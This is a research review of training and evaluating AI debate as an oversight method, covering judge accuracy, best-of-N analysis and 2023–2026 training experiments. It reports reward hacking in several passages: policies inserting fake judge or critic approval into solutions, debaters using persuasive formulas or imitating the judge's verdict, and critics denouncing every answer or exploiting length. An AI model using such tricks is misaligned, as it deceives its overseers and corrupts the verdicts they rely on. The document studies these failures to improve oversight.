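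| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

A better judge or prompt raises the scores in the two columns without a critic and barely changes those in the other two. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy is only 1.9 points and no longer significant. In all three successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic when it saw the critic's opening. The critic's ability therefore seems to limit the judge's score, and the smaller judge gets close to that limit by adopting the critic's opinion.

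This is useful to a developer who can afford to run the larger model once as a critic. It is less reassuring if the developer doesn't trust the larger model, because these critics were not rewarded for misleading the judge. When they were wrong, they usually approved a bad answer rather than inventing a flaw in a good one. A critic rewarded for getting the judge to reject answers might behave differently.

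Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Verdicts based on the opening critique agreed with those based on the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Together with the earlier results on extra rounds, this suggests that a developer who only wants a verdict can save money by stopping after one critique. Long debates might still help when they narrow a dispute step by step, as the one about prime numbers does, but none of these debates did that. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether rebuttals help during training.

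Debate can look bad because the answer key is wrong. Two of the same researchers ran an earlier experiment on the BigCodeBench benchmark. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the answers that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The team blamed ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but the test required nine days. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, but the test marked them wrong. The researchers later revised the instructions or tests of 768 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

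### Selecting answers instead of arguments

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N in 2026 to estimate what would happen to a proposer's answers if a developer rewarded it for winning debates. Its procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N solutions to a question, and M critiques of each solution.
2. After each critique, ask the judge for the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
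4. Calculate how often each solution would win if the proposer drew n solutions and submitted the one with the highest average from step 3.
5. Add up the probabilities of the solutions that are actually correct. The sum is proposer accuracy.

With m = 1, the critic doesn't select, and step 3 gives a plain average over all the critiques. Larger values of n and m mean more optimisation of the proposer or the critic, and one set of samples serves for all of them. If one ranks N solutions from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N), the proposer picks the one at rank r with probability

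(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

This is the probability that no draw ranks above r, minus the probability that every draw ranks below it. In an invented tree with three solutions and two critiques of each, the judge's scores might be:

| Solution | No critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average (m = 1) | Critic selects (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
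| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Without a critic, a proposer who submits a random solution is right 33% of the time and gets an average score of 0.68. If it draws three solutions at random and submits the one with the highest score (n = 3), it submits B 70% of the time, A, the correct solution, 26% and C 4%. Its average score rises to 0.80, but its accuracy falls to 26%. When a critic takes part, A scores highest, so accuracy rises to 70%. Letting the critic select its more damaging critique lowers B's score further but doesn't change the ranking of the three solutions, so accuracy stays at 70%.

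The results with real models were similar. Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge, on 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. The questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check).

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the ten programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles, so a weak judge doesn't always mislead. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both the programming problems and the proofs. This agrees with what Kenton's group found in 2026 with reinforcement learning.

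A rebuttal by the proposer improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs, where the proposer won more often. Perhaps the judge, which couldn't run the proof checker, too readily accepted the proposer's claim that a step was valid. The group also tested whether debate helped only because it involved more text, by giving a lone proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

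### Does a stronger critic help?

Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three sets. The researchers don't conclude that self-play is useless, because with so few questions their method can't detect small improvements, and it becomes noisier as the critic's selection gets stronger. The proposers may also have been optimised too little to start fooling an ordinary critic.

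A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post compared two ways to use additional critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over them had a large effect, while picking the most damaging one had very little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. This affects how to read the main result, because even the "unoptimised" critic's score in the experiment is an average over a pool of critiques. A developer who runs one debate per answer gets only one critique and should expect a noisier verdict.

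Results also varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, the selected critiques were better at finding a specific input that made the program fail. On another, even the best critique found no such input, and selecting critiques reduced accuracy.

In one of the successes, the judge may have checked little. The task was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network, and the proposer had guessed a formula. For a network with a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The judge scored the solution 0.59 after a weak critique that also gave 6, and 0 after a stronger critique that gave 4 and called the formula wrong.

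The correct value is 5. The first step visits one neighbour and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the other neighbour from there takes E further steps on average, where E = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + E), so E = 3. The critic was right to reject the formula, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out its reasoning. The verdict was correct this time, but a similar miscalculation could lead the judge to reject a correct program. Letting the judge reason first hardly changed the group's conclusions about critics and rebuttals.

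### What best-of-N cannot show about training

The full tree for one question has 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Arcadia Alignment puts this at about 52,500 calls to the debater model and $500 per question, plus $3 for the judge. Rebuttals make up about 50,000 of these calls, so another round of replies would be far too expensive. The researchers paid for the full tree so that they could vary the optimisation of each role separately without a training run, but a developer who wants to check an answer doesn't need one.

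They consider a good result with best-of-N necessary for training to work, but not sufficient. In the distance measure used by Gao's group, best-of-N moves a policy by at most

d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Arcadia Alignment applied at most best-of-20 to the proposer, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.4. Gao's group tested best-of-60,000, a distance of 3.2, and reinforcement learning can go further. A critic that still protects the judge at 1.4 may fail at greater distances, and some of the accuracy curves with a critic were already starting to bend down.

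Best-of-N also carries nothing over from one question to the next. If a confident closing sentence slightly improves a solution's score, best-of-N will favour solutions that happen to contain one. Reinforcement learning can teach the proposer to add the sentence to every answer, including answers to questions it has never seen. The researchers say their method cannot detect such universal tricks.

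Best-of-N selection can also make training look less useful than it is. It can only choose among critiques that the model already writes, while a trained critic might learn to find the failing input that none of the 50 samples contained. Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic trained with private reasoning could learn to leave the false ones out. Success with best-of-N is therefore probably not strictly necessary for training to help, and the null result for the critic is only weak evidence about how good a critic could become through training.

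## What did the first debate-training experiments find, from 2023 to 2025?

Experiments at Anthropic in 2023 and New York University in 2024 trained debaters on a judge's verdicts, and in both, the debaters learned to win more debates. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate in the Anthropic experiment, but training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points in the New York University one. Both teams told the debaters which answers to defend, so neither experiment could show whether a model trained on verdicts gives better answers.

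### Claude 2 learns to argue

Radhakrishnan (2023) described the first experiment in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 debated questions with two possible answers about texts from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset used in most debate experiments where the judge can't see the story. A program checked every quotation against the text, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

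A debate consisted of one argument for each answer, and neither debater saw the other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had trouble staying coherent over several rounds. A debater could still try to anticipate its opponent's argument. For example, on a question about where a character named Dan had taken another named Blote, the debater assigned "a prison" pointed out that the story also mentions a time machine factory, and argued that Dan had only pretended the factory existed. The prison was the correct answer, although the program had failed to verify this debater's main quotation.

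The reward was a difference between two logits, the scores that a language model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. If the judge gives answer A the probability p and answer B the rest, the rewards are

debater for A: log(p / (1 − p))

debater for B: −log(p / (1 − p))

The debater for A receives a reward of 0 when p is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. It therefore gains about as much by raising p from 90% to 99% as by raising it from 50% to 90%. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusted the weights that both debaters shared. The team at first added a second reward from a model of people's general preferences, but later found that it made little difference.

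In the first runs, the judge stayed fixed and the debaters found a weakness in it. When they had to defend a wrong answer, they began by conceding that the other answer might look correct "at first glance", then said that a closer look supported theirs. The judge favoured this formula. The problem went away when the team also trained the judge, during the same run, to pick the correct answer. A judge trained this way can learn that the formula is a sign of a false answer.

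This remedy requires correct answers, and Irving and colleagues objected to it for that reason in 2018. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training the debaters on a new task. The team had not yet tried this.

The team trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others. For comparison, it trained a second judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments.

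| Training step | Accuracy of the judge that reads arguments | Accuracy of the judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The second judge learned nothing that carried over to new questions, so the first probably improved because it got better at judging arguments. The figures pool debates between weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise reflects the judge's training. To measure the effect of the debaters' training, Radhakrishnan gave each debater an Elo rating, which is used in chess to predict who will win, and compared the judge's accuracy at different ratings. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both raised the ratings, and their gains added up. But higher ratings had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy, perhaps because models at the time had limited abilities. A large difference in strength between the two debaters seriously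 affected the judge, though less so after training.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later described this experiment as failing to show a significant increase in judge accuracy. That description is fair if it refers to the effect of training the debaters. Judge accuracy did rise by 4.6 points, but the judge was learning from the correct answers.

### A judge fitted to human verdicts

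Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the hidden stories and assigned answers, but trained their judge on human verdicts and froze it before they began training the debaters. They needed a judge that a persuasive model couldn't easily exploit. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even though half of the consultants were defending wrong answers.

In preliminary tests, the team also found two crude tricks that each raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. In one, the debater with the wrong answer began and ended its speech by restating the question and that answer. In the other, the debater ended its speech by imitating the judge's output and declaring itself the winner. Fine-tuning the judge made both tricks ineffective.

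The researchers trained the final judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies that people had judged in experiments by Michael's and Khan's groups, which made it the kind of transcript judge Irving and colleagues had proposed. About 10% of the human verdicts may have been wrong, and none of the transcripts came from the debaters the model would have to judge. The researchers trained the model to state a winner and a confidence, but they got better-calibrated probabilities from how likely it was to write each debater's name.

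The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in a version whose input could fit a whole story. Khan and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on human debaters' arguments, but they had to cut the stories to fit the model's input. The resulting debater was somewhat better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but still weaker than Claude 2.

Arnesen's group first trained Llama to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. In each debate, both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading the openings. The judge read all four speeches.

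### From verdicts to preferences between speeches

A verdict comes at the end of a debate, so it doesn't show which speech made the difference. Arnesen's group used "branching rollouts" to find out:

1. Pick one debater as the target. It writes two versions of its opening speech, while its opponent writes one.
2. Continue the debate separately from each version. In each branch, the target again writes two versions of its speech and the opponent writes one.
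3. Ask the judge for its confidence in the target's answer at the end of each of the four resulting debates.
4. Score each second speech by the confidence at the end of its debate, and each opening by the average of the two debates that contain it.

In an invented example, the judge's confidence might be:

| Target's opening | With one second speech | With the other | Score of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
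| y₀ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| y₁ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

This gives three pairs of speeches to learn from: the two openings, the two second speeches that follow y₀, and the two that follow y₁. The researchers did this once for each side of 1,252 questions, which makes 7,512 pairs and about 10,000 verdicts. They trained a debater on these pairs, used it to produce a second set of the same size, and then trained again from the starting model on both sets.

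They trained with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a model directly on pairs of outputs, with no separate reward model. Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one output was better than the other. The modified version also uses how much better it was. Let C₀ and C₁ be the scores of two speeches, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, and π_ref(y) the probability it had before DPO. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the target preference and the model's current preference are

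P = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

P_model = σ(β log[π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)] − β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)])

Training minimises

L = −P log P_model − (1 − P) log(1 − P_model) − απ(y_w)

The first two terms are smallest when the two preferences agree. The last term is a small bonus for making the better speech, y_w, more probable. The paper puts a plus sign before this term, which would have the opposite effect. The constants for debate were γ = 7, β = 0.5 and α = 0.005.

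For the two openings in the example, P = σ(7 × 0.25) = 0.85. The model starts with no preference, so P_model = 0.5. Leaving out the bonus, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.42 when P_model reaches 0.85. At that point, y₀ is e³·⁵, or about 33, times more likely relative to y₁ than it was at the start. Spread over a speech of several hundred words, this changes the probability of each word by only a percent or two. For the second speeches, which differ by only 0.10, the target is 0.67 and the factor is about 4. With ordinary DPO, the target would be 1 for all three pairs.

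Using the size of the difference made better debaters. The researchers also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence, and tried rewarding the log-odds, as Anthropic had done. After one round of training, these versions beat ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively. Both lost narrowly to the version that used the confidence itself.

### Better debaters and slightly better verdicts

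Arnesen's group used 433 questions to test the debaters at several points in training. Every version debated every other version, and each pair argued each question twice with the sides swapped, since some answers are easier to defend. The model that had only imitated speeches won 31% of its debates against an average opponent, and the fully trained model won 67%. In debates between these two models, the fully trained one won 82.5% of the time.

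Two copies of the same version then debated each other, and the judge was four points more accurate with the fully trained model than with the starting model (p < 10⁻⁶). Four points on 433 questions is about 17 questions. That is too few for such a small p-value if the judge reads one debate per question, so the calculation must pool many debates about the same questions. The repeated debates make it very likely that the trend is real for these stories, but they add no evidence about other tasks.

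Training a consultant, by contrast, produced no upward trend in the judge's accuracy, although the judge sided with the starting model 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time. The table compares the methods by judge accuracy, averaged over the stages of training. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the starting debater picked the correct side when given the choice.

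| Method | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, written independently | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, including replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

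The debater and the consultant also learned to quote differently. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model did. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

To test whether the models had only learned to persuade the judge used in training, the researchers showed the speeches to an ordinary GPT-4o. Across versions of the models, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultants had learned evidently worked only on the training judge.

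An opponent can protect the judge from such tricks, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that, on the evidence alone, the log-odds that the judge accepts a consultant's answer are +1 if the consultant is honest and −1 if it is dishonest. The judge then accepts 73% of honest consultants and 27% of dishonest ones, so it is right 73% of the time. If every consultant learns a style that adds 1 to its log-odds, the judge accepts 88% of honest consultants and 50% of dishonest ones, and its accuracy falls to 69% if half the consultants are honest. In a debate between two copies of the model, both use the style, so its effects cancel and accuracy stays at 73%.

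A trick that works only for wrong answers doesn't cancel out. The formula that Claude 2 learned at Anthropic was such a trick, since the debaters used it when defending wrong answers. An opponent who saw it could have warned the judge, but these debaters never saw each other's arguments.

### Refutation did little of the work

Debate was nine points more accurate than single consultancy, but most of that gap did not depend on debaters answering each other. Ensembled consultancy closed four points by letting the judge hear a case for each answer, and double consultancy closed three more by presenting the two cases side by side. The remaining two points come from everything specific to debate, including the replies.

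Arnesen's group also trained models for debates with a single turn, where neither side can reply. The judge was just as accurate as with two turns, and the researchers concluded that refutation did not yet play a role in its decisions. One of their published transcripts shows a possible reason. The debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling, and in the second turn each says that the other has misinterpreted a character's words, then returns to its own reading. A judge who can't see the story learns little from this exchange.

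The single-turn experiment, however, shows a benefit from training against an opponent. With one turn, the judge reads two independently written speeches in both debate and double consultancy, so the methods differ only in how the models were trained. At the start, the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant. So competing for the judge's confidence made the speeches more informative, even though the models never replied to each other. In preliminary single-turn tests earlier in 2024, the team had found no difference between the two methods (p = 0.38), but only one of the four models in that comparison had been trained with DPO.

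Both experiments tested whether competition makes models present better evidence, and both used a program to check that evidence. They did not test the mechanism in the debate about prime numbers, where Bob forces Alice to defend a false claim. The results may not carry over to tasks with no text to quote, such as judging whether a proof is correct. That fits the inference-only experiments by Kenton and colleagues in 2024, where debate helped much less when the judge could see everything.

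Quotation might also explain why the two training experiments disagree. The amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant during training at Anthropic but nearly doubled at New York University. Khan's group had found that the judge was more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. If verified quotes mainly help the judge, then only the New York University experiment gave its judge more useful evidence as the debaters improved. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiments also used different judges, rewards and training algorithms.

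Both experiments also applied fairly little optimisation. Anthropic's training results stop at step 50. Arnesen's group ran two rounds of DPO, whose β parameter kept the debater close to the starting model. Since the verdicts came in two batches, the judge had only one chance to respond to habits the debaters had picked up. Judge accuracy rose, which is encouraging for training of this length, but much longer training might still produce arguments that fool the judge. The researchers warned that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with drawn-out arguments.

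### What assigned answers leave out

The loss in the 2024 experiment always compares two speeches for the same answer. If one speech for a false answer earns 0.35 and another earns 0.25, training makes the first more likely, even if speeches for the true answer earn 0.7 on average. Half of the training pairs therefore train the model to defend wrong answers better. Anthropic's reward has the same limitation, because each debater's prompt also named its answer.

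The closest result to proposer accuracy in either experiment comes from Arnesen's group. Before DPO, their debater chose the correct side on 66% of questions, a test the group used to sort the questions by difficulty. Giving the fully trained debater the same choice would have been an easy first test of whether learning to win debates makes a model favour the truth. Both experiments assigned debaters their sides, which Kenton and colleagues list as one difference from their own 2026 work, in which the model chooses its answer.

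For a developer who wants debate only as a check on answers, judge accuracy is the right measure, and the 2024 result is encouraging. She could train two debaters on verdicts about old questions, then have a judge read their debate about a new one. Based on the results with these stories, she could expect the judge to be right slightly more often than with untrained debaters.

### Few new results in 2025

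Hardly anyone published further training experiments with judged debates in 2025. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reviewed earlier work on training debaters and named only the experiments from 2023 and 2024, and one concurrent with their own. Carro and colleagues, writing that October, also mention no experiments between the 2024 one and those of 2026. Lang and colleagues published a study of weak-to-strong generalisation in 2025, but it used debate to get better labels from a weak model.

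The closest new result came from *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), which trained models on a judge's explanations of its verdicts. The debaters were four models with about 7 billion parameters each that could see images, and the judge was a larger, text-only model. Whenever two models gave different answers to a question about an image, each defended its own answer over two rounds of debate and gave the judge a description of the image.

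On these disputed questions, the judge was right about 59–60% of the time after a debate, whichever debater took part. The strongest debater alone was right on 55% of its disputes, and the weakest on 31%. Consultancy did almost as well as debate with the strongest model (60%) but much worse with the weakest (47%), because weak consultants convinced the judge far more often than they were right.

Adhikari and Lapata then trained models to take an image and a question and produce the judge's written reasoning and chosen answer. Nobody checked whether the judge's answers were correct. The researchers tested each model on a set of questions not used to train it, and the table shows accuracy averaged over three such sets.

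| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy verdicts | Trained on debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (not one of the debaters) | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (one of the debaters) | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

This is evidence that training on debate verdicts can improve a model's own answers, which the two earlier experiments couldn't provide. Some of the gain may come from the judge, a strong reasoning model whose style of reasoning the smaller models could pick up. But the same judge also wrote the explanations in consultancy, which helped one model only a little and made the other worse, even though there were about twice as many of them. The difference between the last two columns, 8.7 and 2.5 points for the two models, is therefore a better estimate of what the opponent contributed.

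The training examples also included the judge's reasons, so they preserved much more of the debate than a stored number such as 0.2 would. The models learned by imitating these fixed examples and received no reward for winning, so they could not search for answers that the judge would overrate. Adhikari and Lapata left reinforcement learning to future work.

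## Does training on verdicts make the answers better, or only the arguments?

In two experiments from 2026, training on debate verdicts improved a model's answers to mathematics problems. The arguments became more forceful but no more honest, and in both experiments the critic learned to win with empty objections. The researchers could measure whether the answers improved because the proposers, unlike the debaters trained in 2023 and 2024, chose their own answers.

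In both experiments, one set of weights plays proposer and critic, a frozen model judges, and every training step uses new debates about newly written solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers, but in their main comparisons they used them only to measure accuracy and to train another model by RLVR, as an estimate of the best result they could hope for.

### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

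Wells and colleagues, whose experiment Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model. They compared four kinds of training:

| Training | What happens before the proposer gets its reward |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | The judge reads the solution alone |
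| Two-turn debate | A critic attacks the solution, then the judge decides |
| Four-turn debate | The critic attacks, the proposer replies, the critic makes a final statement, then the judge decides |
| RLVR | A program compares the answer with the known one |

They expected consultancy to give the worst results and RLVR the best, with debate in between. With Llama as the judge, accuracy on questions held out from training rose in all four runs, and both forms of debate ended up above consultancy and below RLVR, as expected. When a copy of Qwen judged instead, the four runs no longer clearly differed. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

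In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, agreement between the verdicts and the truth fell steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn debates, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge was misled by the same tactics, but more slowly and less often.

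Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, which rewarded the critic for getting solutions rejected but not for honesty, and which always had it speak last.

### How a judge can be wrong and still teach

The proposer's accuracy could keep rising because the training algorithm compared attempts at the same question. For each question, it ran eight debates, averaged the proposer's eight rewards, and subtracted that average from each one. A solution whose reward was above average became more likely, however low the average was.

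Let k be the share of the attempts that are correct, a the judge's chance of accepting a correct solution and b its chance of accepting a wrong one. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the average reward is ka + (1 − k)b. After subtraction, the expected rewards are

correct solution: (1 − k)(a − b)

wrong solution: −k(a − b)

Both depend on the judge only through the difference a − b. In an invented example, five of the eight attempts are correct, and the critic then learns to denounce everything:

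| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge accepts a correct solution (a) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Chance that it accepts a wrong solution (b) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Judge accuracy | 83% | 54% |
| Average reward | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Correct solution, after subtraction | +0.23 | +0.09 |
| Wrong solution, after subtraction | −0.38 | −0.16 |

The judge is now little better than a coin, yet training still favours correct solutions.

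The push towards correct answers is less than half as strong, though. With one yes-or-no verdict per debate, the judge would now reject all eight attempts in about 14% of groups, so every attempt in those groups would get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing from the question. If a fell to 0.05 and b to 0.01, this would happen in 75% of groups. If the critic found an objection that worked better against correct solutions than against wrong ones, a − b would become negative and the proposer would learn to give wrong answers.

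Wells and colleagues warn against reading much into their results. The published curves come from a single random seed. They had hoped for a positive result and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. The debaters' prompts also contained a note about seeking the truth, and nobody had tested its effect. Accuracy rose even under consultancy, so some of the improvement didn't depend on a critic. Some of it may have come simply from the models learning to finish within the limit of 768 tokens (word fragments) on everything they wrote at each stage, including their private reasoning.

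### Two points, or 45% of the gap

Kenton's group at Google DeepMind published a larger experiment in August 2026. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, with half used for training and half for validation. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

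After each solution, the critic could reason privately at any length, but the judge saw only a short critique. The proposer's reward r was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic received 1 − r. At each step, the training program picked one turn at random, had the policy write several versions of it, and continued each debate to a verdict. This resembles the branching debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. It also let the program compare several critiques of the same solution, whereas Wells and colleagues compared their critics on eight different solutions, some much easier to attack than others.

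The baseline was RLAIF with no critic, in which the same judge read only the solution. The table gives peak accuracy on the validation problems.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as the share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR that debate recovered:

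(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The 45% is less precise than it looks because its denominator comes from a single RLVR run. If that run's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the same two points would be 66% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's true peak was higher than RLAIF's, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. Their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, although most of the variation comes from differences in difficulty between problems.

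Under RLAIF, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps and stayed there. On a task without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful to them than one that briefly reaches a similar level.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton's group cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. This gave the proposer much less chance to exploit the judge by any given step than the RLAIF policy had. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long a slower run without a critic would have stayed stable. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, since debate's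 accuracy stayed level long after it stopped rising, and in a later experiment, adding a turn to the debate made the judge more robust.

The researchers also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018, in which debaters lose the ability to expose lies and then start lying again. They matched each version of the proposer with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved over roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer over the first 40%, and then each seemed to stop. The researchers saw no clear cycles, but they could have missed slow ones because they compared only neighbouring versions.

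### Measuring a hacked judge

Kenton's group defined reward hacking as a decline in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

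A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. The measure catches a judge that accepts too much as well as one that rejects too much. Suppose three judges each read 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | MCC | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 66 | 18 | 84% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
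| Fooled by the proposer | 74 | 3 | 77% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 | 24 | 44% | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The second judge's accuracy looks respectable only because most solutions are correct. The two fooled judges have the same MCC, but the one fooled by the critic leaves a bigger difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If k is the share of solutions that are correct and q the share that the judge accepts,

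MCC = (a − b) × √(k(1 − k) / q(1 − q))

so MCC measures how large that difference is relative to the overall variation in the verdicts. It also pools all the problems. A judge could score fairly well by recognising hard problems, on which most solutions are wrong, and still be poor at telling two attempts at one problem apart, which is what a policy has to learn from.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily under reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. It remained stable for much longer with debate.

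The RLAIF policy used crude tricks, such as writing in an authoritative tone, taking unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declaring the problem faulty. Its main trick was to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

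One of these solutions is to a problem about a boss who puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order. Whenever the secretary has time, he types the letter on top. At lunch he mentions that he has already typed letter 8, and the task is to count the orders in which he might type the remaining letters. The policy assumed that letter 9 would arrive before he typed anything else, counted the possible subsets of the first seven letters, and answered 128. It then wrote approving remarks on behalf of the judge and a nonexistent critic, including "Bob can't find flaws." The judge accepted the answer, but it was wrong, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after he has typed several of the others. If j of the first seven letters are left, there are j + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all subsets gives 704.

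A critic could have pointed this out in two sentences. In a debate from about two-thirds of the way through training, the critic did something similar. The proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower limit for one quantity, assumed that some choice of numbers reached the limit, and answered about 15.86. The critic objected that no three real numbers reach it. The judge worked through the objection, agreed and rejected the answer. (The true minimum is about 15.97.)

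It isn't surprising that a judge with no critic became unreliable. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model on its own verdicts fails for a structural reason: the model's verdict on an answer it is shown doesn't track whether the answer is correct.

Kenton's group also found that tricks for fooling the judge carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With RLVR, reward on the training problems rose well above reward on the validation problems. With a model judge, the gap was much smaller, with or without a critic. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy hacked the judge sooner. They suggest that a model judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas each problem takes more specific skills to solve. A small gap between training and validation reward is therefore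 not evidence that the policy is learning the subject, since it can also mean that the policy has found a trick that works across problems.

### Without a word limit, the critic hacked the judge

The good results for debate depended on keeping the critic's output short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They think that with current models and rules, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

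They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized every word over the limit. All three limits gave similar results, and the researchers pooled the runs. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

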